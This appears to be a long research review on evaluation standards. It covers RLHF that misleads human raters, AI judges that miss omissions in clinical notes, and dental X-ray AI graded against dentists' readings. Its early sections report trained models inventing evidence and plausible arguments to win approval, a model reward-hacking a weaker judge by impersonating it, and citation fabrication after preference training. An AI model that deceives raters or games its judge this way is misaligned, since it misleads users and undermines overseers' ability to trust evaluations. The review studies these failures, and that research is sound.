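| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
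| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The third column is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters judged to be right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after rates cover wrong answers to the same questions. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. Their abstract gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in each case.

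The models hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that adapts the study's chart for the general reward, puts the change in correctness at −1.8 points, against the 9.4-point rise in approval. On the reading task, more than 40% of the raters' verdicts were wrong even before the training, when random guessing would get 50% wrong. After the models were trained on the task-specific reward, the raters got more than half wrong.

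The raters worked at least as hard when judging the trained model's output. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

The raters' written comments and the models' answers suggest how it happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes nonsense, and its argument sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained version produced consistent arguments with plausible quotations. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the rater gave those statistics as a reason for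 agreeing. Inventing plausible evidence goes further than the confident tone that swayed Hosking's crowdworkers. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, which pushed the students towards relying on tests. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

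Wen and colleagues also trained models on the known answers instead of a stand-in for human judgement. These models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which is decent evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

### What the reward model never received

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-analysis presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the training was ordinary. Planning to build on the study, they first repeated its reading experiment with the general reward. As in the original, the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models each favoured a single letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The starting model that the original team released already answered B to 88.5% of questions.

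This led them to check the code, where they found two problems with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could only distinguish true arguments from false ones by how they sounded. The language model received only the first 482 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify whether these openings contained enough information to answer the question. By its classification, 88.6% of the openings used for training and 86.4% of those used for validation did not. These figures depend on one model's classifications, although GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the whole story.

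If the model can't find out which answer is right, and the reward doesn't depend on which is right, training can only make its arguments sound more convincing. Chandna and colleagues consider these conditions major bugs, the kind a company training a commercial model would try hard to avoid.

They then fixed the set-up and trained again. They gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2, which can't process that much text, with the newer Llama 3.1. They had the model reason before answering, and told the reward model to distrust any quotation that did not match the story. This time accuracy rose along with reward and ended above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original.

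In a further run, Chandna and colleagues withheld the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but something about the older model or its prompts must have contributed to the decline. Chandna and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result is fragile. It does not entirely refute that result, because the main finding of Wen and colleagues was that people's approval rose while correctness did not improve, which is compatible with accuracy staying at chance.

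The re-analysis did not repeat the human study, so it cannot show whether people's approval would have risen again. The team also did new training in only one of the three settings, leaving out the task-specific reward, which had the same missing story, and the programming task. They found a milder version of the problem in programming, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Programs also had a tight length limit, which may have encouraged dense code. The team said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect in programming. They blame the gaps on a tight academic budget, as each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

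### The original authors' reply

The post includes a reply from the original team, who say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate real raters who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They say that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and they think many companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may face the same problem. They also point out that they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They still maintain that the reward model's flaws differ enough from the weaknesses of real people for the effect on people to count as unintended, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

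The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened stories. Some raters do judge without reading the source, and a reward model trained on their choices would be nearly as unable to check answers against it as this one was. But the raters in the study had the passage and three minutes to search it, so the reward model had less information than the raters it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues add that in the earlier research the design drew on, judges without the story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Raters' lack of time also doesn't justify withholding the full story from the model that has to answer the question.

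A reader could not easily have learned of the design from the original paper either. An appendix table lists no passage among the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also lists none for the language model, which did receive part of one.

None of this casts doubt on the finding that people with the passage in hand accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained ones. It does change the kind of training that the result describes. In most of the reading examples, neither the model nor the reward had the evidence needed to settle the question, so the experiment, perhaps by accident, studied what happens when both lack the same information. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document can supply the document. That remedy isn't available when the model has never learned a fact and its raters don't know it either, and the original result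 may be a better guide to that case than to reading comprehension.

### How large the effect is in ordinary training

Both sides agree that the incentive exists. Chandna and colleagues call it clearly true in theory and say it has already shown up in commercial systems trained on feedback from their users, which they distinguish from the judgements of hired raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data bias the reward, and then the model, towards agreeing with the user. The size of the effect in ordinary training on hired raters' judgements is still unclear. Rerunning the human study might settle it, but nobody seems to have published a rerun.

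The closest experiment from 2026 uses an AI judge instead of a human one. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model accepted its solution. The judge received the whole problem and solution, so the objection about missing text does not apply. Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained passages in which the model impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

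A human rater would notice a solution written as if by its own examiner, so these figures can't stand in for figures from human raters. Even so, training on a weak judge's verdicts helped before it did harm, and the researchers could see the turning point only because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, a developer would have seen only a rising reward. The model learned to exploit the judge sooner when the judge compared two solutions side by side.

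Training the same model to also act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge decided, raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and kept accuracy from collapsing. Rewarding correct final answers directly gave 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic's objections to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for the effect in open models that others had trained and released. Citations suit this test because an invented reference looks like a real one until somebody searches for it. The study put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to "base" models, which have learned only to continue text, and to versions that had gone through later stages such as preference training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the base models and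 56.7% in the later versions. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the later versions but generally not in the base models. A simple preference model that judged only the surface features of citations, not whether they existed, scored the later versions' output higher 86% of the time because that output contained more citations.

One would expect this if raters had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. Naboulsi still answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Before collecting any data, Naboulsi had predicted that the later training would increase fabrication most on the questions that most strongly encouraged it, but it did not. A model that has learned to follow instructions may also produce citations simply because someone asked for them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether the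 fabrication changes with it.

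## Doctors and AI judges looking for missing information in clinical text

Most of the raters described so far lacked the knowledge or the time to check what they were reading. Doctors reviewing medical text have the knowledge, so the errors they miss are better evidence of inattention. Omissions are also easier to study in clinical text, because researchers can usually compare it with a patient's message or a recorded consultation.

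### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested how well doctors catch mistakes in these drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

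In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. In a survey afterward, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. Two drafts stated something wrong. One misspelt a medicine's name, and the other gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two drafts left out an urgent warning. One did not flag signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

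The physicians were about equally bad at catching both kinds of error. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of them failed to deal with each error, so five to seven succeeded. Five caught the ketoacidosis omission. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians caught a quarter to a third of each kind, and concludes that human reviewers miss omissions, but no more often than they miss the other kind.

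That counts against the still-common idea that people are especially blind to omissions. In *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) suggest that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. Biro's study is too small to settle the matter. It had two drafts of each kind, and when five of 20 physicians catch an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%.

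The two omissions were also easier to catch than some others, because the patient's message described the symptoms and the ketoacidosis draft gave a wrong explanation that a physician could object to. An omission is harder to notice when everything in the reply is correct, as in the paracetamol answer that didn't warn about cold remedies.

### Missing knowledge or inattention

Lack of knowledge probably explains little of this. Primary care physicians learn the signs of blood clots and ketoacidosis in training, and Medical Economics describes the child's signs as textbook. Spotting a misspelt medicine depends more on attention than on knowledge. The vaccination advice is the most likely exception, because recommendations change and some physicians may not have kept up.

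Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention functional fixedness, in which a plausible answer on the screen makes it harder to think of another. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all the misses. Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, but at least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited each faulty draft and still left the error in place. A clearer test would show physicians the child's symptoms without a draft. If most of them recognised ketoacidosis, the draft must have misled the physicians who saw it and missed the diagnosis.

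The cause of a missed error matters because extra reviewers can make up for lapses of attention. Suppose each physician has a 30% chance of catching an error, independently of the others. A majority vote of three would catch it only 22% of the time, but at least one of the three would catch it 66% of the time. Clinics would therefore catch more errors by acting on a single objection, though they would also get more false alarms. The gain shrinks if the same fluent draft makes all three less careful, and disappears if none of them knows the current vaccination advice.

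Clinical training doesn't guarantee a better score at finding errors. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people found errors in mental-health chatbot replies. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real errors found with the share of flags that were correct. Licensed providers scored 0.43, patients 0.62 and the general public 0.67.

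I would not read much into that ranking, someone might say, and the numbers bear the doubt out.

The researchers started with 233 people and dropped everyone who scored below 0.2, which left 55, including nine providers and 15 members of the public. They treated an answer as correct if three people from different groups all agreed on it, and a senior expert settled disagreements. A clinician who was the only one to notice a fault would lose marks for it unless that expert agreed.

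### Language models and deleted lines

Developers increasingly give this kind of checking to LLM judges, and the evidence of a particular weakness in spotting omissions is stronger for them. *AbsenceBench* tested 14 language models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, then asking which were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. An ordinary file-comparison program can find the deletions without error.

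The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 0.71, and no model scored above 0.40 on code. The researchers then tested three of the models on documents with foreign lines inserted instead. The three models found nearly all the inserted lines in poems (about 0.995) and most of those in code (at least 0.86).

The researchers' explanation is that these models use attention to match what they are looking for against the text, and a deleted line leaves nothing to match. Placeholders improved performance by an average of 35.7%, which fits this explanation. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for anyone checking a long document for one lost fact.

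These models date from early 2025, so the scores are out of date. But the task was unusually easy in one respect, because the model had the complete original beside the copy. A judge checking a clinical note has only the conversation, which uses different words in a different order, and must decide what the note should have kept.

### Making a note with a known gap

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) tests judges on that harder task. Its four authors, led by the physician Sebastian Fox, work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools. They studied notes like those written by AI scribes, programs that draft a medical record from a consultation.

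To measure whether a judge notices omissions, the team needed to know exactly what each note was missing. They first looked at two public collections of simulated consultations, where each consultation had a reference note by a clinician. They had a language model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, one that could change how a reader understood or treated the patient. Notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind. In one note, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

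The 100% figure depends on a strict audit by a single model, and the notes in one collection were deliberately brief. A good note can leave out much of a conversation. Still, anyone using these notes as an answer key would penalize a scribe for recording things the clinician left out.

The team therefore built its key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each consultation, and three model critics checked the list. The team tested this method on consultations they had written themselves, and the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the team's own lists. It also found 13 important facts that the team had missed, mostly negative findings and advice on when to seek further help.

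The team used these lists to repair the clinicians' notes, then removed one fact from each. Removing a fact completely was difficult because the notes stated about a third of their facts more than once. An allergy, for example, might appear in the history and again in the plan. A model had to find every mention before the team could delete them. Models from different developers then checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed. In other notes, the team deliberately left a fragment or a second mention in place.

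The main test set has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 complete notes. Language models did nearly all the construction and checking. No outside clinician has confirmed that the removed facts should be in a note. The team calls this its main unresolved question.

### Near chance on omissions

The team tried eight versions of a simple LLM judge. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for important omissions. Some gave a verdict and others a score out of ten, and the team queried each version once or eight times.

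One measure was how often a judge gave the faulty note a lower score than the complete version of the same note, with a tie counting as half. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would get 0.5. The eight judge versions got between 0.79 and 0.94 when the fault was something added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission.

In practice, a judge sees one note and has no complete note to compare it with. Under these conditions, the best version of the judge flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other versions flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones.

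Asking the best version of the AI judge eight times instead of once raised its score on omissions only from 0.585 to 0.634. Repeating the question can't correct a weakness that all the answers share, as with the raters who knew three points out of five. Rewording the instructions didn't make the judges usable either.

The team ran these judges on one OpenAI model with step-by-step reasoning turned off, to match the budgets of commercial evaluations. With reasoning on, one judge improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions, but it also improved on added and altered content, so the gap between omissions and those errors remained. Given the same simple instructions, a Google model flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of complete notes, so some of the failure was specific to the OpenAI model.

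### Listing the facts and checking each one

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for. The method that partly worked turns it into a series of questions about named facts:

1. A language model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported and repeated facts, then grades the rest by how much it would matter to lose them.
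3. The judge decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. A model looks again for each fact reported absent, and has to quote the passage if it finds one.
5. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is still absent.

For example, if a patient says she is allergic to the antibiotic clindamycin, the judge has to check the note for that allergy, and its absence is enough to raise a flag.

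For the last step, the team first tried averaging the verdicts into a single score for how much of the list the note covered. Complete notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average. In a smaller test, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of notes with omissions, while the average caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms.

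Most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts. When the team gave a simple judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for separate verdicts on a similar list raised it to 0.79. Human raters might also benefit more from marking each point on a list than from just being given the list, but the study didn't test people.

The second version of the method uses a single prompt, produced by software that repeatedly rewrites a judge's instructions and keeps the rewrites that score better. The resulting prompt also has the judge list facts and then check them. It worked well only after the team allowed the model to reason at length. They ran the prompt three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two runs scored it below ten out of ten.

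The table compares both versions with the best simple judge, first on the test notes and then on real notes from three commercial scribes. Detection is the share of notes with an omission that a method flagged, and false alarms are flags on notes without an omission.

| Method | Test notes: detection | Test notes: false alarms | Real notes: detection | Real notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
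| Best simple judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| List and check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

On the test notes, the two versions caught 39.7% and 58.9% of the critical omissions. The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note and the longer procedure about 45 cents, but only the longer procedure names the missing fact. It is worse at spotting invented content, because a false statement removes nothing from the list. When the note still mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere, the longer procedure caught none of the 57 omissions and the single prompt caught four.

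The method may succeed because it copies the way the team built the test. The team's best evidence against this is that a cruder recipe, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, did about as well at telling faulty notes from complete ones. The team also reports that Fox, a physician who had designed the tools but didn't know which judge had said what, sided with the longer procedure in all ten of the disagreements with the simple judge that they examined. The team has released its prompts and test notes so others can check the results, which matters given the company's commercial interest.

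### What real notes add

The false-alarm rates rose sharply on real notes because those notes were less complete. The three scribes had omitted facts throughout, while each test note had only one planted gap. At the rate the team found, 154 of every 1,000 notes would contain an omission. Based on the rates in the table, the single prompt would flag 131 of those and about 374 others, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. After the team adjusted the threshold for real notes, the detection rate was 32.2% and the false-alarm rate was 5.2%.

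Some of those false alarms may be real omissions that Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) missed in their count. For *One note in three*, they ran 142 consultations through the three scribes. AI searches proposed thousands of possible errors, and two AI reviewers then rejected any they could reasonably dispute. The reviewers upheld about 32% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6% of the suspected omissions. Omissions made up 23% of confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in three earlier audits.

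A strict standard explains at least part of this. When the researchers replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of all suspected errors upheld in a sample rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Often no firm line separates an omission from a reasonable decision to keep a note short, so the number of omissions depends heavily on who decides what counts as one.

Even a perfect version of the method could only catch omissions of information that is in the transcript. If the doctor never asks about allergies, the transcript has no allergy to list and the note passes. Most questions to chatbots come with no transcript. Hussain and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions thoughts of self-harm and is told to talk to a friend or relative. The reply lacks a crisis line and any suggestion of professional help, but the user's message mentions neither. Someone who knows what a good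 reply needs would have to write the list, and could leave things out too.

### AI critiques as an aid to reviewers

An AI system can point out possible faults for a human reviewer to judge, rather than replace the reviewer. In an early OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. The critic sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones.

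Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply the idea to omissions in medical summaries. Their system highlights sentences in the source document instead of writing a critique. A language model rates every source sentence five times for importance and five times for how well the summary covers it. The system highlights a sentence when its average importance is above one threshold and its average coverage is below another. The researchers set both thresholds using documents with known omissions, aiming for the system to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average.

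In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians who had the source document but not the system's highlights found 50.4% of the omissions. With the highlights, they found 60.3%, and reviews took no longer. Coverage rose further, to 79.0%, but that figure appears to count omissions the system highlighted whether or not the clinician acted on them. If so, clinicians passed over nearly a fifth of the omissions even though the system had marked the relevant sentence. They may have disagreed that those sentences mattered, or stopped paying attention to the highlights.

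Too many highlights would make the second explanation more likely. To meet its target, the system highlighted 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts and 66% of those in the records behind hospital discharge summaries, or about 236 sentences per patient. A clinician who has to read two thirds of the record saves little effort, and help would be most useful with long records.

The thresholds also depend on someone's judgement of what is important. Bedi and colleagues had GPT-5 label the important sentences, using a human-written summary as a guide. Its labels matched clinicians' judgements nearly as well as two clinicians matched each other. But one of their five collections was also one of the two in which the Composo team found material discrepancies in every clinician's note it checked. If a summary left out something important, GPT-5 may have labelled it unimportant, and the system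 would then learn not to highlight it.

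## Dental X-ray systems graded against dentists reading the same image

Unlike the physicians who checked AI-drafted replies, a dentist reading an X-ray may not have the necessary evidence. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation at the tip of a tooth root, usually due to infection, that destroys the surrounding bone. The bone loss can appear on an X-ray as a dark patch, but small lesions often don't show. Most researchers who test AI systems for finding these lesions compare them with dentists who looked at the same X-rays. If a lesion doesn't show on the image, the dentist calls the tooth healthy, and a system that does the same is scored as correct.

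Dentistry is a useful case because researchers can find out what dentists missed by examining tissue from cadavers or taking a cone-beam CT scan, which shows the jaw in three dimensions. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) combine this evidence with an audit of 44 AI studies to work out what the reported accuracy figures could mean.

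### What the X-ray does not show

The key evidence comes from 67 teeth in the jaws of unclaimed bodies. Raters who did not know the tissue results found 27% of the tissue-confirmed lesions on a single digital X-ray view, 38% when they also had a view from another angle, and 89% on 3D scans. These percentages are each method's sensitivity, the share of real lesions it detects. Specificity is the share of healthy teeth that a test correctly identifies as healthy.

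The 27% figure comes from one series of cadavers, and nobody knows how well it applies to living patients. In a study of dogs, X-rays showed 77% of lesions. In 1,508 teeth of living patients, they showed 55% of the lesions visible on 3D scans. The scans also miss some lesions, so the X-rays probably showed less than 55% of all lesions.

Whether a lesion shows on a dental X-ray depends partly on its size and location. In a computer simulation built from a cadaver's jaw, lesions confined to the spongy inner bone were invisible below 1 mm at the incisors, 2 mm at the premolars and 3 mm at the molars. Two dentists reading the same X-ray of a molar will therefore tend to miss the same small lesions.

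Dentists also disagree about what they can see. Two specialists who independently read 1,717 X-rays disagreed on 22% of the teeth. A majority vote could settle some of those disagreements, but it couldn't reveal a lesion that the image doesn't show.

### What the 44 studies used as their standard

In 33 of the 44 studies, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image the AI system received. Another study used a public collection of X-rays whose makers had not disclosed how they labelled them. Only six had an independent standard for whether a lesion was present at the time, of which five used 3D scans and one used tissue. Two more used the outcome of treatment years later, which tests a forecast, and the remaining two combined the image with other information.

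Eleven of the systems read 3D scans, which are better images, but none of their developers had a reference standard independent of those scans. Only 17 of the 44 studies reported a figure for agreement between the people who made the labels, so it is hard to judge how reliable the labels were in most of the studies.

These counts describe the studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary found, and another search would find a different set. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to help screen and code the studies. They checked every classification of a reference standard against the sentence it was based on, but no second person repeated the coding.

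### From agreement to detection

Suppose a developer reports a sensitivity of 0.90 against dentists' readings, meaning that the system flags 90% of the teeth the dentists flagged. To see what this would imply about disease, take 1,000 teeth that all have lesions, and suppose dentists find 27% of them.

The dentists find 270 lesions, and the system flags 90% of those, or 243. The dentists miss the other 730. The system has a specificity of 0.98 against the dentists, so it flags 2% of the teeth that they pass. If it also flags 2% of the missed lesions, it finds about 15 more. The total is 258 out of 1,000, a true sensitivity of about 0.26. As a formula:

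Se(true) = Se(AI) × Se(human) + (1 − Sp(AI)) × (1 − Se(human))

Se(AI) and Sp(AI) are the system's sensitivity and specificity measured against the dentists, and Se(human) is the dentists' own sensitivity measured against something better.

The calculation assumes that, among the teeth the dentists flagged, the system flags those with lesions as often as those without. It assumes the same for the teeth the dentists passed. Such a system would respond to disease only through its effect on what a dentist would have said. Alkhattab and Bokhary call the result a scenario and warn against using it to correct any published figure.

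A system that had learned from dentists to treat faint signs as healthy bone might flag even fewer of the lesions the dentists missed. To allow for that, they multiply the second term by (1 − λ). When λ (lambda) is 0, the system flags these lesions at its ordinary rate of 2%, and when λ is 1, it flags none of them. They describe λ as the share of the dentists' missed lesions that the system also misses, but that doesn't quite fit their formula, because a system with λ at 0 already misses 98% of them.

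| Lesions that dentists find | System's true sensitivity, λ = 0 | System's true sensitivity, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (one film view, cadavers) | 16.1% | 14.4% |
| 27% (one digital view, cadavers) | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| 38% (digital views from different angles, cadavers) | 35.4% | 34.2% |
| 55% (living patients, against 3D scans) | 50.4% | 49.5% |

The choice of λ matters much less than how many lesions the dentists find, because the system flags hardly anything that the dentists don't (its specificity is 0.98).

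The system's true sensitivity can also be higher than the formula gives, because some of its apparent false alarms may be lesions that the dentists missed. Alkhattab and Bokhary say the size of this effect can't be inferred from a study that uses the same images. We can still calculate an upper limit if we assume how common lesions are and that dentists never flag a healthy tooth. Suppose 500 of 10,000 teeth have lesions. The dentists find 135 and pass the other 9,865 teeth, and the system flags 2% of those, about 197. Its true sensitivity would be 64% if all of those flagged teeth had lesions, and 24% if none did. In a clinic where a third of teeth have lesions, the upper limit falls to about 30%, because the dentists miss many more lesions while the system still flags only 2% of the teeth they pass.

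### Why a copy can outscore a better model

The same problem arises whenever the standard contains errors. Suppose the standard for a set of yes-or-no questions is right 90% of the time, and a model is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 85.5% of questions (0.95 × 0.90) and both are wrong on 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10). They also agree when both are wrong, because each question has only one wrong answer, so the model scores 86%.

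If the dentists' readings are right 90% of the time, a model that copies them exactly scores 100%, while a model that never makes a mistake scores 90%. Anyone choosing by score would pick the less accurate model.

With independent errors, an imperfect standard makes a good model look worse than it is. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports this effect when both a medical test and its standard depend on unreliable expert readings. If the standard's own accuracy is known, simple algebra can undo the damage. In the yes-or-no example:

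true accuracy = (agreement − 0.10) / 0.80

The correction turns an agreement of 86% back into the correct 95%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three correction methods of this kind for medical tests, all of which require the test's errors to be independent of the standard's. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* describes this assumption as reasonable when, for example, the test and the standard work by different mechanisms. A dentist and an AI system reading the same X-ray don't meet that condition, though a blood test and a scan might.

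For the copy, the formula gives an accuracy of 112.5%, which is impossible and would reveal the shared errors. But shared errors can also produce a plausible figure. Suppose a model repeats all ten of the standard's mistakes in 100 questions and adds twelve of its own. It agrees with the standard 88% of the time and is right 78% of the time, but the formula puts its accuracy at 97.5%.

### One product against two standards

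Issa, Jaber and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis*, tested Diagnocat, a commercial AI system for dental images, on 20 X-rays showing 60 teeth. A radiology expert and a trainee read the same X-rays and found 13 unhealthy teeth. Diagnocat flagged 12 of those, a sensitivity of 92.3%.

Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci (2025), in *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*, tested Diagnocat on X-rays of 339 teeth from patients in London who were due for root canal treatment and had also had 3D scans for earlier research. Two root canal specialists read the scans and two others read the X-rays, neither pair knowing what the other had found. The scans showed lesions in 121 teeth. From the X-rays, Diagnocat found 47.9% of them and the specialists found 65.3%.

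Alkhattab and Bokhary warn against blaming the whole difference on the standard, because the two studies also differ in size, design, patients and test conditions. They offer the pair only as an illustration. But Allihaibi and colleagues published enough figures to work out how the specialists and Diagnocat judged each group of teeth, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Who flagged the tooth on the X-ray | Lesion on the 3D scan | No lesion on the 3D scan |
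|---|---|---|
| Both | 57 | 0 |
| Specialists only | 22 | 5 |
| Diagnocat only | 1 | 10 |
| Neither | 41 | 203 |

The specialists flagged 84 teeth on the X-rays, and Diagnocat flagged 57 of those. If the researchers had used the specialists' readings as the standard instead of the scans, Diagnocat's sensitivity would have been 68% rather than 48%.

Chance could explain the gap between 68% and 92%, since a result of 12 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 64% to nearly 100%. Differences between the images could also explain it, since the London teeth were mostly molars, where lesions are harder to see, while Issa and colleagues chose clear, high-quality images. Their expert and trainee agreed 98% of the time, but this doesn't show how many lesions both had missed.

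The London figures also test the scenario formula. With the specialists as the standard, Diagnocat had a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.96, and the specialists found 65% of the lesions. From these figures, the formula predicts a true sensitivity of 0.46, close to the 0.48 the researchers measured. For this one product in one hospital, the system behaved much like the imitator the formula assumes.

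The specialists missed 42 lesions, and Diagnocat missed 41 of those 42. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have missed about 22 of them. Some overlap is inevitable because faint lesions are hard for both people and software to detect. Allihaibi and colleagues suggest that Diagnocat also inherited human limitations by training on X-rays that experts had labelled. The counts can't separate these two explanations.

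If an X-ray contains no trace of a lesion, only another kind of image will help. If it contains a trace that dentists don't recognise, a system could learn to spot it from labels based on 3D scans, but a system trained to reproduce dentists' labels learns to ignore it. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study in which measurements of an X-ray's texture distinguished some of these hidden lesions from healthy bone.

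Making Diagnocat more sensitive did not clearly solve the problem. When the researchers lowered its threshold for flagging a lesion from 50% probability to 30%, it found 85 of the 121 lesions, including at least six that the specialists had missed. But the number of healthy teeth it flagged rose from 10 to 48. At that rate of false alarms, it would have flagged about nine of the specialists' 42 missed lesions by chance.

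### A standard that penalises correct answers

A system can also be marked wrong for finding something the reference standard misses. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence in detecting periapical lesions*, Albochi, Kamel and colleagues (2026) gave Diagnocat 3D scans of 177 teeth. They compared its results with a person's reading of ordinary X-rays of the same teeth, and with two specialists' reading of the scans.

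Diagnocat's specificity was 71% against the X-ray reading and 93% against the scan reading. The first figure was lower because the software flagged 32 teeth that the person reading the X-rays had judged healthy. The published counts show that the specialists who read the scans found lesions in 27 of those teeth, which suggests that the X-ray reader was usually wrong about them. Albochi and colleagues nevertheless discuss the 71% figure as a possible sign that the software mistakes normal anatomy for disease.

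The 93% may be too high because the specialists read the same scans as Diagnocat. A tooth with a lesion that the scans failed to show would count as healthy for both. A system with better information than its reference standard is instead wrongly graded as too cautious or too bold.

### Independence, accuracy and validity

Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish three properties of a reference standard. Independence means people determined the reference answer without using the data the system received. Accuracy means the answer is usually correct. Validity means it answers the question the developer claims to be testing.

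A specialist's reading of a 3D scan is independent of the X-ray but imperfect. Scans revealed 89% of the lesions in the cadaver study, and they do less well on teeth that already have root fillings. A careful panel can read an X-ray more accurately than one tired dentist, but its readings still depend on the image, and its members can share errors for other reasons too. For a chatbot's factual claim, a source that neither the rater nor the model relied on could provide a similar independent check.

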